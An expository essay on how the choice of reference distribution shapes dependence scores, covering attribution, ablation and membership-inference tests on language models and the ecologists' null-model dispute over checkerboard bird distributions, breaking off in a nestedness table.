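# Choosing the reference distribution when detecting what a model's output depends on

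## Why detecting dependence needs a comparison

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a question typed into a chatbot, and computes an output from it. Researchers, auditors and courts often want to know what a particular output depends on, which could be a word in the question, one of the model's internal components, or a document the model was trained on. Separate research fields study these questions, each with its own vocabulary, but their methods all compare what the model did with what would have happened under some alternative, which a person has to choose.

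An output depends on X if the output would differ if something else replaced X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) presents the best-known account of such dependence, philosopher David Lewis's, in which one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis later widened the definition to cover chance, so that the first event need only have been much less likely without the second. This wider version suits language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word.

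Asking what would happen "without" something requires choosing what would replace it. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, discusses a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" brings it slowly to the station, and "express" brings it there fast. Suppose someone sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive. Choosing local rather than broken caused them to arrive, but choosing local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives a medical example: smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" therefore has no meaning without a stated alternative.

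Some scholars think this conclusion is too strong. Schaffer's opponents hold that the switch setting either was a cause or was not, and that the choice of alternative affects only which causes are worth mentioning. In epidemiology, some researchers require a precise alternative because losing weight through exercise and losing it through liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that obesity could then no longer count as a cause at all. These disputes are about what the word "cause" covers. Whichever side is right, a detection method has to produce a number, and that number comes from a comparison with one particular alternative.

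### The general form

Most of these methods compute some version of the following:

score for X = statistic under the target − the same statistic under the reference

The target is the model, input or dataset that contains X. The reference distribution, or reference for short, is the model, data or set of values on the other side of the comparison. The statistic can be anything measurable on both sides, such as the probability of a given answer. Some methods take a ratio, which becomes a difference once one takes logarithms. What fills the reference slot varies:

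- Input attribution, which scores the parts of an input, compares the output on the real input with the output when a baseline, meaning a stand-in value such as zero, replaces one or more parts.
- Ablation compares the intact model with the same model after a researcher has overwritten one component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input.
- Contrastive decoding generates text from the difference between two models' predictions, and the model whose predictions it subtracts is the reference.
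- Anomaly detection compares a new case with a collection of cases that someone has accepted as normal.
- Memorization tests compare the model's probability for a document with its probability for documents outside the training data, or with another model's probability for the same document.
- Influence scores estimate how an output would change if the developer had trained the model without a given example, so the reference is a model that usually does not exist.

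Even within input attribution, methods differ in what they mean by an "absent" feature. Most models need a value for every part of their input, so a researcher cannot just leave one out. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, examined 26 methods and found that some replace the feature with zeros, default values, a blurred image or values drawn from other data, while others train a separate model that never had the feature. The methods also differ in which model behavior they measure and how they combine the results of many removals into one score per feature. Two methods that match on both can still give different scores because they replace the missing feature differently.

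### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A publisher wants to know how much a language model's predictions depend on one article in its training data. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The article's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean log-likelihood per token, measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The values are negative, and a value closer to zero means the model predicts the text better.

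| Model | Mean log-likelihood of the article (nats per token) | Target's gain over this model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −2.10 | |
| Earlier checkpoint | −2.30 | 0.20 |
| Model trained identically without the article | −2.12 | 0.02 |

The checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saved before training reached the article. The target gained 0.20 nats per token over the checkpoint, so it gives the typical token of the article about 22% more probability. The last row uses a counterfactual model, which is the same model trained in the same way except for the one thing under test. The target's gain over this model is 0.02 nats per token, or about 2% more probability.

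Both subtractions are correct. The checkpoint comparison measures how much the model improved at predicting the article over the rest of its training, from all causes together. That training also included many other texts, some of them on the article's subject. The extra training is a nuisance difference, which is a difference between target and reference other than the one under test. Common nuisance differences include topic, difficulty and date. Greenland shows that when an analyst uses a stand-in for the true alternative, the estimate is off by the gap between the stand-in and the true alternative. Here the gap is −2.12 − (−2.30) = 0.18, nine tenths of the apparent effect.

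The publisher will rarely have the counterfactual model, but may have a similar article on which the developer never trained. Suppose this second article gains 0.19 nats over the same checkpoint. Most of the first article's 0.20 then cannot be due to training on it. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves 0.01, which is closer to the true 0.02 than 0.20 was. It is still only half the true value, because no two articles gain exactly alike, but averaging over many matched pairs would reduce that error. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment on the language model OLMo 2. Papers that never entered the training data gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that could be attributed to training on a paper itself.

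The checkpoint is an under-constrained reference because it leaves in nuisance differences, which an analyst then mistakes for the effect. A reference can also be over-constrained, which means it already contains part of the effect and so hides it. Suppose the developer deletes the article and retrains, but a reprint from another website stays in the data. The retrained model still learns most of the text, and the gain shrinks toward zero. This reference is over-constrained for a publisher who asks whether the model learned from the text, but it is the right one for someone who asks only about the copy on the publisher's own site. Philosophers call such a case overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim shot by several assassins at once, who would still have died if any one of them had not fired.

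### Statistical terms

One gain from one article proves little, since scores also vary by chance. A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to reject, usually that the effect is zero. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) define it precisely for training documents in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. In their hypothetical, the developer has already collected the document and flips a fair coin before training, deleting the document on heads and keeping it on tails. The null hypothesis is that the coin came up heads, so the model was trained without the document.

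A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value is a sign that the data fit the whole set of assumptions badly, but does not identify which assumption is wrong. If the publisher tested a thousand articles and each gained about 0.20 nats over the checkpoint, the p-value for "the average gain is zero" would be tiny. That would not be evidence that the model was trained on those articles, because articles outside the training data gain almost as much.

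A test gives a false positive when it flags a case without the effect, and a false negative when it misses a case with the effect. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the effect that the test flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of cases with the effect that it flags. Statistical power is the probability that the test will reject the null hypothesis if an effect of a stated size exists, and it is fixed before the study begins. A test with 30% power misses such an effect 70% of the time, so its failure to find dependence is weak evidence that there is none.

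Many detectors return a score, and the user must choose a threshold above which to flag a case. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a fairly high AUC can still miss most positives when the threshold is set to keep false positives rare. For example, if a test's scores for members (documents in the training data) and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart, its AUC is 0.76, but a threshold that flags 1% of non-members catches only about 9% of members.

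For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, 2021) argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier membership tests did poorly on that measure. *ReCaLL* (2024), which proposes another test, fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, on the grounds that wrongly calling a document a member can be much more harmful than missing one.

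The false-positive rate itself depends on which non-members serve as the reference. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. An auditor who measures the rate on unrelated documents can therefore report a much lower rate than the one that matters in a dispute over a particular text.

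Zhang and colleagues identify a deeper mismatch. Under their null hypothesis, a test's false-positive rate is an average over models, found by training many models without the document and counting how often the test flags it. Outsiders cannot do this for a large commercial model because they do not know its training data and could not afford to retrain it. They usually hold the model fixed and average over other documents instead. The two averages can differ widely. Suppose that a model's loss (its log-likelihood with the sign reversed) on a document it never saw is 0 in half of possible training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other document outside its training data is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the first document in half of the runs, but its false-positive rate measured on the other documents would be zero.

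### Matching the question and estimating the reference

A score can mislead because the reference does not fit the question, or because the researcher has estimated a fitting reference badly. Better estimation fixes only the second problem. Even if the publisher averaged the gain over the checkpoint across a million articles, the result would still measure the model's overall improvement since that date. The counterfactual model does fit the question, but its −2.12 comes from a single training run. A second run with different random settings might give −2.11 or −2.13, which would change the gain to 0.01 or 0.03, so the publisher would need more runs to estimate it more reliably.

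*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) makes the same separation in its procedure for input attribution. The user first asks a contrastive question, which fixes the reference, and only then approximates the scores and their uncertainty. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, a useful reference is the essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than all the essays.

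Their experiments show both problems. A loan model gave a high-income applicant a default-risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the risk score when the reference was all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was accepted applications. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error does not explain the difference and more data would not remove it. In a model of bicycle rentals, the problem was sampling error. With 100 reference inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1.

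*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimation error from measuring a quantity that the claim is not about. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found "responses" to photographs in a dead salmon. The analysis did not correct for running many tests at once, which is an estimation error with a known fix. Another example in the paper needs a different fix. Given the internal activity of a language model with random weights, a simple classifier predicts with some success whether film reviews are positive. Above-chance accuracy on a trained model therefore cannot show that training taught it about sentiment, and the untrained network is a better reference than chance for that claim.

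An output does not necessarily have one correct reference. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on a network that forecasts a small chaotic system. Because they knew the system's equations, they could compute from the physics what each family of methods should produce. The families measured different things, and none was simply a better approximation to a single true explanation. The system has only three variables, but there is no reason to expect those differences to disappear in a larger one.

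This leaves the choice of reference to the person asking, and it matters when they make it. Someone who tries several references and reports the most striking score violates an assumption behind every p-value, that nobody chose the analysis for its result. Ecologists call such references null models and have argued since the 1970s over which features of real data they should preserve.

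## The ecologists' dispute over what chance alone would produce

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published a study of the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, off New Guinea, that drew on more than a decade of fieldwork. Some pairs of species never shared an island. Among the fruit-eating pigeons, for example, an island might have one species or another but never both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution, because the two species' islands were mixed together like squares of two colors, and attributed it to competition for limited resources. Ecologists use the term "assembly rules" for general statements about which species can live together. Gotelli, in *How Do Communities Come Together?*, counts Diamond's study among the rare publications that change the direction of a field.

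Two species can also occupy different islands by chance. If two species are each placed at random on 5 of 41 islands, there is a 50% chance that they never share one. The version of the Bismarck data that ecologists later analyzed covers 41 islands and 150 species, which form 11,175 pairs, so some pairs would never share an island even if no birds competed. Inferring competition from the pattern requires knowing how many such pairs chance alone would produce.

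### Shuffling a table of species and islands

Connor and Simberloff (1979), in *The Assembly of Species Communities*, tried to supply that number. They used a null model, which is a procedure that generates data as they would look without the effect under test, while holding chosen features of the real data fixed. Their starting point was a presence-absence table with a row for each species, a column for each island, and a 1 wherever the species occurs. A computer then rearranged the 1s at random, many times over, under three constraints:

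- Each species occupies as many islands as it does in reality.
- Each island has as many species as it does in reality.
- Each species occurs only on islands whose number of species falls within the range found on the islands it really occupies.

The first constraint accounts for some species being more widespread than others, and the second accounts for some islands holding more species than others. The third accounts for species that live only on species-rich islands or only on species-poor ones.

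Diamond had not published the Bismarck records in full, so Connor and Simberloff could not test the original claim directly. They studied other island faunas instead, including the birds of the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu) and the birds and bats of the West Indies. Many of the patterns Diamond's rules predicted also appeared in the shuffled tables, which apparently contained no competition.

An invented table with three species and four islands shows how the shuffle works.

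| Real table | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Islands occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Species C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species on the island | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

If the islands lie in a row, A and B form a checkerboard. To shuffle the table, the computer looks for two species and two islands such that each species occupies one of the islands and they do not occupy the same one. It then exchanges their places. Species A is on island 3 but not island 2, and species C is on island 2 but not island 3, so the computer can swap them:

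| After one swap | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Islands occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Species C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Species on the island | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The totals are unchanged, but A and B now share island 2, and the only exclusive pair is B and C. A real table has too many arrangements to list, so ecologists make a long series of swaps and take samples along the way. This example is small enough to count every arrangement.

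| What the null model holds fixed | Possible tables | Average number of exclusive pairs | Share of tables in which A and B are exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species totals | 216 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Species totals and island totals | 15 | 1.20 | 40% |
| Both totals and the range of island richness | 6 | 1.33 | 100% |

The real table has one exclusive pair. That is twice the average when only the species totals are fixed, but slightly below the average when the island totals are fixed too. Three species are far too few for a significant result either way, but fixing the island totals still reverses the direction of the comparison.

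The 100% in the last row is more serious. Species C occurs only on islands with two species, so the third constraint keeps it on islands 1 and 2 (and rules out the swap shown above). That leaves one place on each of the four islands for either A or B, so the two can never share an island. A test of that pair against this null model could not detect competition even if it were the only reason that A and B live apart.

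### Reversals in real data

Ecologists had already seen such a reversal with an older measure of competition, the number of species per genus. Since Darwin, biologists have expected species of the same genus to compete hardest with each other because they are close relatives. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than the nearest mainland, and in the 1940s Charles Elton took this as a sign that close relatives struggle to coexist on islands.

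But islands also have fewer species altogether, and a small random sample contains fewer species per genus than the list it comes from. If a mainland has 20 species, two in each of 10 genera, five species drawn at random will belong to about 4.5 genera on average, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1 without any competition. *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli 2001) recounts that a botanist named Maillefer worked this out in 1929 by drawing species from a shuffled deck of cards, and that ecologists ignored this line of work for decades. In 1970, Simberloff compared islands with random communities of the same size and found slightly more species per genus on the islands than expected. Islands therefore seemed to show competition between relatives when compared with the mainland ratio, but showed the opposite when compared with random draws. Gotelli suggests that related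 species tend to end up in the same places because they have similar needs and similar abilities to cross water.

A second case concerns plots of body size against population size, with one point per species. Researchers often notice an empty corner, such as the one where large, abundant species would be, and suspect a biological limit. One null model spreads the points evenly over the plot, which makes the empty corner look striking. Another keeps the real body sizes and population sizes but shuffles how they are paired. If 10% of species are large and 10% are abundant, only 1% will be both when the two traits are unrelated, so the corner should be almost empty. Gotelli reports that many data sets differ significantly from the first model but not from the second.

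Gotelli concludes that there is no single correct null model. I would make a slightly narrower claim here. Comparing data with the even spread also tests whether small and large species are equally common, which few people asking about a limit on large animals want to know.

### Objections and replies

Diamond and his colleague Michael Gilpin replied to Connor and Simberloff in 1982. They read the 1979 analysis as supporting the opposite conclusion, that three faunas were grossly non-random and the test was unworkable for a fourth. They also listed several faults in the null model.

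One of these was dilution, the loss of a real effect when it is averaged with many cases in which it could not occur. Connor and Simberloff had counted exclusive pairs among all species, but a pigeon has little reason to compete with an owl. *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions* (Connor, Collins and Simberloff, 2013) gives figures for the Bismarcks. Of the 11,175 pairs, only 102 are congeneric, meaning that both species belong to the same genus. Of the 1,511 exclusive pairs, 27 are congeneric. If competition had produced 10 of those 27, it would have raised the congeneric count from 17 to 27, an increase of 59%. The count among all pairs would have risen from 1,501 to 1,511, or 0.7%, which would be very hard to tell from chance.

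Connor and Simberloff's side accepted this objection. It is now standard to test only pairs of species from the same genus or the same guild (a group of species that live off similar resources), and the 2013 analysis did so. Researchers still have to decide which species belong to each guild, and that analysis used the guilds Diamond had defined in 1975.

The restriction makes a visible difference in the Bismarcks, where 26% of congeneric pairs are exclusive, compared with 13% of other pairs. These raw percentages don't account for how many islands each species occupies, so they are not yet evidence of competition. Close relatives may also live on different islands because they evolved separately, on islands that few birds travel between.

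A harder objection is that competition may already have shaped the totals that the shuffle holds fixed. Suppose a weak species once lived on 20 of 41 islands, and a stronger rival, found on 15 of those 20, has driven it from every island they shared. The weak species now occupies 5 islands. A null model that preserves this total places the species on 5 islands at random, and about 9% of these placements include none of the rival's 15 islands. The result is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, although competition has removed the species from three quarters of its range. With the original total of 20, the chance of no overlap would have been less than one in a million, but nobody counted the birds before the rival arrived.

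Colwell and Winkler (1984) named this problem the Narcissus effect in *A null model for null models in biogeography*. A null model with this problem is an over-constrained reference, in the terms of the previous section. According to Gotelli, researchers who use one tend to accept a false null hypothesis and so miss real competition.

The constraints can also be so tight that only the real table satisfies them. This happens when the table is perfectly nested, meaning that each island's species are all present on every richer island. Every "random" table is then identical to the real one, so the test cannot detect anything. Real tables are rarely perfectly nested, but the closer they are to it, the fewer other arrangements are possible. Diamond and Gilpin complained that the constraints sometimes made it impossible to generate a null distribution, and that the method could not recognize a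 checkerboard, as happened with species A and B above.

Connor and Simberloff replied to the general charge, and Gotelli endorses their reply. Their null hypothesis was that the pattern is random with respect to one mechanism, not that nature has no structure. A null model may therefore preserve as much other structure as the biology warrants, provided that it excludes the mechanism in question. This is right in principle, but a species total does not divide neatly into a part due to competition and a part due to everything else.

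Dropping the totals is also risky. Large islands collect many species, so a null model that ignores island totals will tend to make species look as though they associate with each other. Such a model would be an under-constrained reference, with island size as the nuisance difference. Ecologists use the term "Jack Horner effect", which Gotelli credits to J. Bastow Wilson, for null models that reject the null hypothesis even when the data are entirely random.

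The same tension affects the species pool, the list of species that the null model may place on the islands. If competition drove a species out of the whole archipelago before anyone surveyed it, the species has no row in the table, and shuffling cannot add it. A longer list taken from the mainland would include it, but would also include species that could never have crossed the water or found a suitable habitat. Their absence from the islands would then count as a pattern to explain. Later ecologists developed explicit geographic criteria for choosing the pool, but Gotelli notes that the information needed for more elaborate null models is usually missing.

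### Putting the map back

A presence-absence table records which species live on which islands, but not where the islands are. If one species lives only in the east of an archipelago and another only in the west, their rows look just as exclusive as those of two species on alternating islands. Diamond's original definition required the islands to be interspersed, to separate the effect of competition from that of distance. This requirement was overlooked in most of the argument that followed, and in 2013 Connor and Simberloff took responsibility for part of the confusion, since the table had been their idea.

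By then they could use the bird records from Diamond's own islands, which Diamond and the biologist Ernst Mayr had published in 2001. Diamond's side used them first, in *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* (2009), where James Sanderson, Diamond and Stuart Pimm compared each pair of species with a million shuffled tables. They called a pair "unusually negative" if fewer than 5% of the shuffles had it sharing so few islands. Testing pairs one at a time avoids dilution but requires a very large number of tests. With 11,175 pairs in the Bismarcks, up to about 560 could fall below a 5% threshold by chance, so the number of unusual pairs must also be compared with what chance would produce.

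Collins, Simberloff and Connor published their own analysis of the Bismarck birds in 2011. In *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*, Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011) objected that the analysis left out over 80% of the available data and one of the two archipelagoes, included four species by mistake, and used far too few shuffled tables. They wrote that correcting these faults would have strengthened the evidence for competition.

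The 2013 analysis by Connor and colleagues was broader. It covered the Bismarcks, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, and for the first two it used the data that Sanderson and colleagues had released. It also redefined the pattern, counting a pair of species as a "true checkerboard" only if they never share an island, have at least one island group in common, and have ranges that overlap more than they would if each species were distributed independently of the other.

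To measure a range, the researchers drew the smallest convex outline around all the islands a species occupies. They calculated the overlap of two ranges by dividing the area inside both outlines by the area inside at least one, then rescaling so that the pair's maximum possible overlap is 1. They then made 1,000 shuffled tables to find how much overlap to expect. In the Bismarcks and the Solomons, the shuffle could move a species only within the island groups where it actually occurs, because Mayr and Diamond had described serious barriers to movement between the groups.

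Very few congeneric pairs passed:

| Congeneric pairs | Vanuatu | Bismarcks | Solomons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 102 | 97 |
| Never share an island | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| Never share an island, but ranges overlap | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| True checkerboards (overlap above expectation) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| True checkerboards (overlap significant at the 20% level) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the exclusive pairs drop out because their ranges do not touch. In the Solomons, this is true of 19 of the 23 pairs, and each of the 19 consists of species confined to different island groups. A null model that let birds land anywhere in the archipelago would be under-constrained, because it would treat the effects of barriers to travel as evidence of competition.

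The researchers used a lenient threshold of 20%, rather than the usual 5%, to miss fewer real cases. Even so, they estimated the test's power to detect a single true checkerboard among the Bismarck congeners at 54%, rising to 75% for three. They accept that they could have missed one or two. But with only 14 candidate pairs left in the two archipelagoes, they could hardly have missed a widespread tendency. At least for this threshold, the number of shuffles matters less than Sanderson and colleagues' earlier complaint might suggest, because 1,000 independent shuffles estimate a proportion near 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

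As a check, Connor and colleagues also compared related pairs of species with unrelated pairs. If competition shapes the distributions of relatives, the two kinds of pair should differ in how many islands they share for a given overlap of ranges. They found no significant difference in any archipelago, with p-values of 0.979 in Vanuatu, above 0.999 in the Bismarcks and 0.971 in the Solomons. These values are suspiciously high. If the shuffled tables accurately represented nature without competition, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three above 0.97 would be very unlikely. Related and unrelated pairs were more alike in the real data than in almost all the shuffles, so the shuffled tables probably differ from real archipelagoes in some unintended way.

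Their other argument from unrelated species is that these form most of the true checkerboards. Under the looser definition, the Bismarcks have 11 among species of different genera and only 2 among congeners. Since unrelated species seldom compete, the researchers ask why anyone should attribute the other 2 to competition. The question is fair, and the 11 show that checkerboards can arise in other ways. But pairs from different genera are over a hundred times as numerous as congeneric pairs. True checkerboards make up about 2% of congeneric pairs and 0.1% of the rest, a difference in the direction Diamond's theory predicts. In the Solomons the pattern is reversed, with none among congeners and 60 among the rest, and two cases are too few to support a conclusion either way.

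Restricting the shuffle to known island groups can also hide the effects of competition. If competition keeps two species in separate groups, every shuffled table preserves the separation, and the definition of a true checkerboard excludes the pair from the start. The null model is then over-constrained for testing whether competition shapes where birds live in general, though it suits the narrower question of whether competition maintains Diamond's interspersed pattern. The restriction removes one error but makes this one possible, and the distribution data alone cannot show which is larger.

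Diamond, Pimm and Sanderson (2015) raised a version of this problem in a comment on *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions* (2013). They argued that treating each archipelago separately misrepresents what limits a species, and that the analysis should have used each species' entire range. They also objected that the paper lacked range maps and records of vagrants, which are birds that reach an island without establishing a breeding population. Their example was a pair of cuckoo-doves, *Macropygia mackinlayi* and *Macropygia nigrirostris*, whose mapped ranges seemed to them to call for an explanation involving competition.

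Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015), in a reply also titled *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions*, pointed out that Diamond had set the convention of working within archipelagoes. The two doves occur in the same island group and never share an island, but their ranges do not overlap significantly more than expected. A map cannot show this, because it shows how much the ranges overlap but not how much they would overlap by chance. The reply is convincing on this point but weaker on entire ranges. Connor and colleagues doubted that a wider analysis would change the result, but they had not run one either, and they conceded that the result could differ.

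They replied that vagrant birds may fail to settle for many reasons besides competition, such as predators, a lack of suitable habitat or too few arrivals to start a population. That is true, but vagrants are evidence against one rival explanation, that the species cannot reach the island. A null model that assumes such a species cannot cross the sea would be too strict.

By then both sides were arguing about which birds could have lived where, which they could not determine from their tables. Connor and colleagues had already written in 2013 that only careful field observations and experiments would show which species compete. Ecologists can more easily find out how often a given null model errs, because they can test it on artificial tables whose structure they have chosen.

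## How ecologists tested their null models on data with a known answer

Gotelli argued in 2001 that ecologists should test null models on two kinds of artificial table. They can use random tables to measure how often a null model detects a pattern that isn't there, and tables with a known pattern mixed with noise to measure how often it misses a real one.

Gotelli's *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (2000) had already tested nine shuffling procedures in this way. A procedure can hold the species totals exactly, use them as probabilities, or ignore them, and it can treat the island totals in any of the same three ways, which gives the nine combinations. The procedure that holds both totals exactly is Connor and Simberloff's 1979 shuffle without its constraint on the range of island richness.

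Gotelli paired each procedure with four indices, each of which summarizes a table in a single number:

- The number of species pairs that never share an island.
- The number of different combinations of species found on the islands.
- The variance ratio, which is the variance in the number of species per island divided by the sum of the variances of the separate species.
- The C-score, which measures how far species avoid each other without requiring that they never meet. For each pair, one multiplies the number of islands that only the first species occupies by the number that only the second occupies, and then averages over all pairs.

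For example, two species that live on 5 and 4 islands have a C-score of 5 × 4 = 20 if they share no island, and 3 × 2 = 6 if they share two. The variance ratio depends only on the totals for each species and each island, so it is useless with a shuffle that keeps both sets of totals. Excluding that pairing left 35 combinations of measure and shuffle to test.

### False alarms and missed patterns

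Gotelli made the random tables from real records of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, with 55 occurrences. For one kind of table, he scattered the 55 occurrences anywhere. For the other three kinds, he kept each species' number of islands and chose the islands at random, with chances that were equal, proportional to the island's number of finch species, or proportional to the logarithm of its area. He made 100 tables of each kind and compared each one with 1,000 shuffles. A result in either 5% tail counted as significant, so a sound test should have flagged about 10% of the tables.

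| What the shuffle holds fixed | Share of random tables flagged, average over indices | Share flagged with the C-score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total number of occurrences (complete shuffling) | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Island totals | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Species totals | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Both totals | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The averages for the other five procedures, which use at least one set of totals as probabilities, ranged from 0.14 to 0.57.

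Most of the false alarms come from ignoring how common each species is. Some of the finches live on one island and others on many, but complete shuffling puts every species on about three islands. Two species on three islands each can have a C-score of up to 9, while a species on one island and another on five can reach only 5. The shuffled tables therefore tend to score higher than a table in which some species are more common than others, whether or not the species compete.

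The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion about real data. The finches' C-score is 3.79. Complete shuffling produces an average of 7.21, so by that standard the finches share islands more than chance predicts. With both totals fixed, the average is 2.75 and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand scores as high as the real table, so the finches seem to avoid each other.

To measure missed effects, Gotelli used a table of 20 species and 20 sites that Diamond and Gilpin had published in 1982 as an example of what a null model should detect. Of its 190 species pairs, 100 never share a site. Nearly every combination of shuffle and index detected a pattern this extreme, so Gotelli added noise gradually, exchanging two random cells in every row and repeating the tests after each round until the table was random.

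A good test should be significant at first and lose significance as the pattern is destroyed. The C-score with both totals fixed did this, remaining significant until about half of the cells were out of place. The counts of exclusive pairs and of species combinations lost significance much sooner, because a single stray record can break a perfect exclusion. Some other pairings of statistic and null model were still significant when no pattern was left.

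Gotelli recommended the C-score with both totals fixed for lists of species on islands, which differ in size and so in how many species they can hold. For standardized samples from a uniform habitat, he recommended fixing only the species totals. One such data set came from 25 ant traps in a Virginia field, 13 of which caught nothing. A shuffle that used the trap totals as probabilities never placed an ant in the empty traps, as though ants could not go there. Compared with the results of that shuffle, the species significantly avoided each other (p = 0.007). When every trap had an equal chance, none of the four indices was significant.

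Gotelli also offered the noise test as a reply to the objection that fixed totals hide competition, but it is only a partial one. Exchanging cells within a row never changes how many sites a species occupies, so the exclusion in this test affects only which sites those are. The test did not include competition that changes a species' total, as when a rival drives the species from most of its islands.

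Ulrich and Gotelli (2013) later found, in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, that any table with pairs of species that avoid each other can also be reordered to highlight pairs that occur together. The same null model can therefore classify one table as segregated, aggregated or nested. Ulrich and Gotelli concluded that this casts doubt on earlier findings based on the recommended combination, the C-score with both totals fixed.

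### Sampling the null model evenly

Even a well-chosen null model gives wrong p-values if the computer samples it unevenly. The shuffle should be equally likely to produce every table with the same totals as the data. In 1998 James Sanderson and colleagues proposed replacing swaps with a procedure they called the Knight's Tour. It fills an empty table one cell at a time, backing up whenever no remaining cell fits the totals. Sanderson and colleagues used it on the birds of Vanuatu and found no significant pattern where swapping had shown one. They concluded that earlier results were generally flawed.

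A small example shows how both procedures can go wrong. Suppose three species occur on 1, 2 and 1 islands, and three islands have 1, 2 and 1 species. Exactly five tables have these totals. In one of them, the species on two islands shares neither island with another species.

| Procedure | Chance of the table with no sharing | Chance of each other table |
|---|---|---|
| Even sampling | 20% | 20% |
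| Knight's Tour | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Swapping, keeping the table after each successful swap | 25% | 18.75% |

The Knight's Tour reaches the table with no sharing too rarely because placing the first mark in any of five of the nine cells, the center and the four corners, rules that table out. Swapping reaches it too often because four swaps lead to it and only three lead to each of the others. The C-score counts the swaps available from a table and averages that count over pairs of species. Swapping therefore favors tables in which species avoid each other, which makes real avoidance slightly harder to detect. Counting each failed attempt at a swap as another copy of the current table removes this bias.

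In practice the bias of swapping matters little. Gotelli and Ulrich (2011), in *Over-reporting bias in null model analysis*, cite a reanalysis of 271 published tables in which an unbiased version of swapping changed only five results. For the Vanuatu birds, a version of the Knight's Tour that retreats at random agreed with swapping, so the surprising 1998 result was probably an artifact of the sampler. Gotelli had complained that some ecologists made sweeping claims for their methods after analyzing a single real table. When two methods disagree, such a table cannot show which one is wrong.

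*A fast and unbiased procedure to randomize ecological binary matrices* introduced the Curveball algorithm, which samples all tables with given totals with equal probability and can handle tables with more than 100 million cells. *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks* (2018) proves that Curveball and two extensions of it are unbiased. These proofs rule out sampling bias as a source of error in estimating the reference distribution, but they don't show whether the totals should be fixed.

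### Nestedness and the cost of avoiding false alarms

That choice greatly affected research on nestedness, the pattern in which the species on poorer islands are also present on richer ones. Wirt Atmar and Bruce Patterson proposed in 1993 that nestedness arises because species die out in a predictable order as habitats shrink. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012), in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, report that most real tables look significantly nested when the shuffle has no constraints, but only about 10% do when it keeps both totals.

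The unconstrained shuffle treats all species as equally common and all islands as equally suitable. If some species are common and some islands are rich in species, a table will tend to look nested even if extinctions follow no order. This reference is therefore under-constrained as a test of Atmar and Patterson's explanation.

The figure of 10% has its own problem. Ulrich and Gotelli (2007), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Nestedness Patterns*, tested six null models and eight indices on 200 random tables, 200 nested tables and 288 real ones. Three combinations illustrate the range:

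| Null model and index | Random tables flagged | Nested tables detected | Real tables called nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shuffling, index N1 | 87% | 96% | 74% |
| Island totals fixed, species drawn in proportion to their totals, index N0 | 19% | 76% | 42% |
| Both totals fixed, index N1 | 7% | 41% | 13% |

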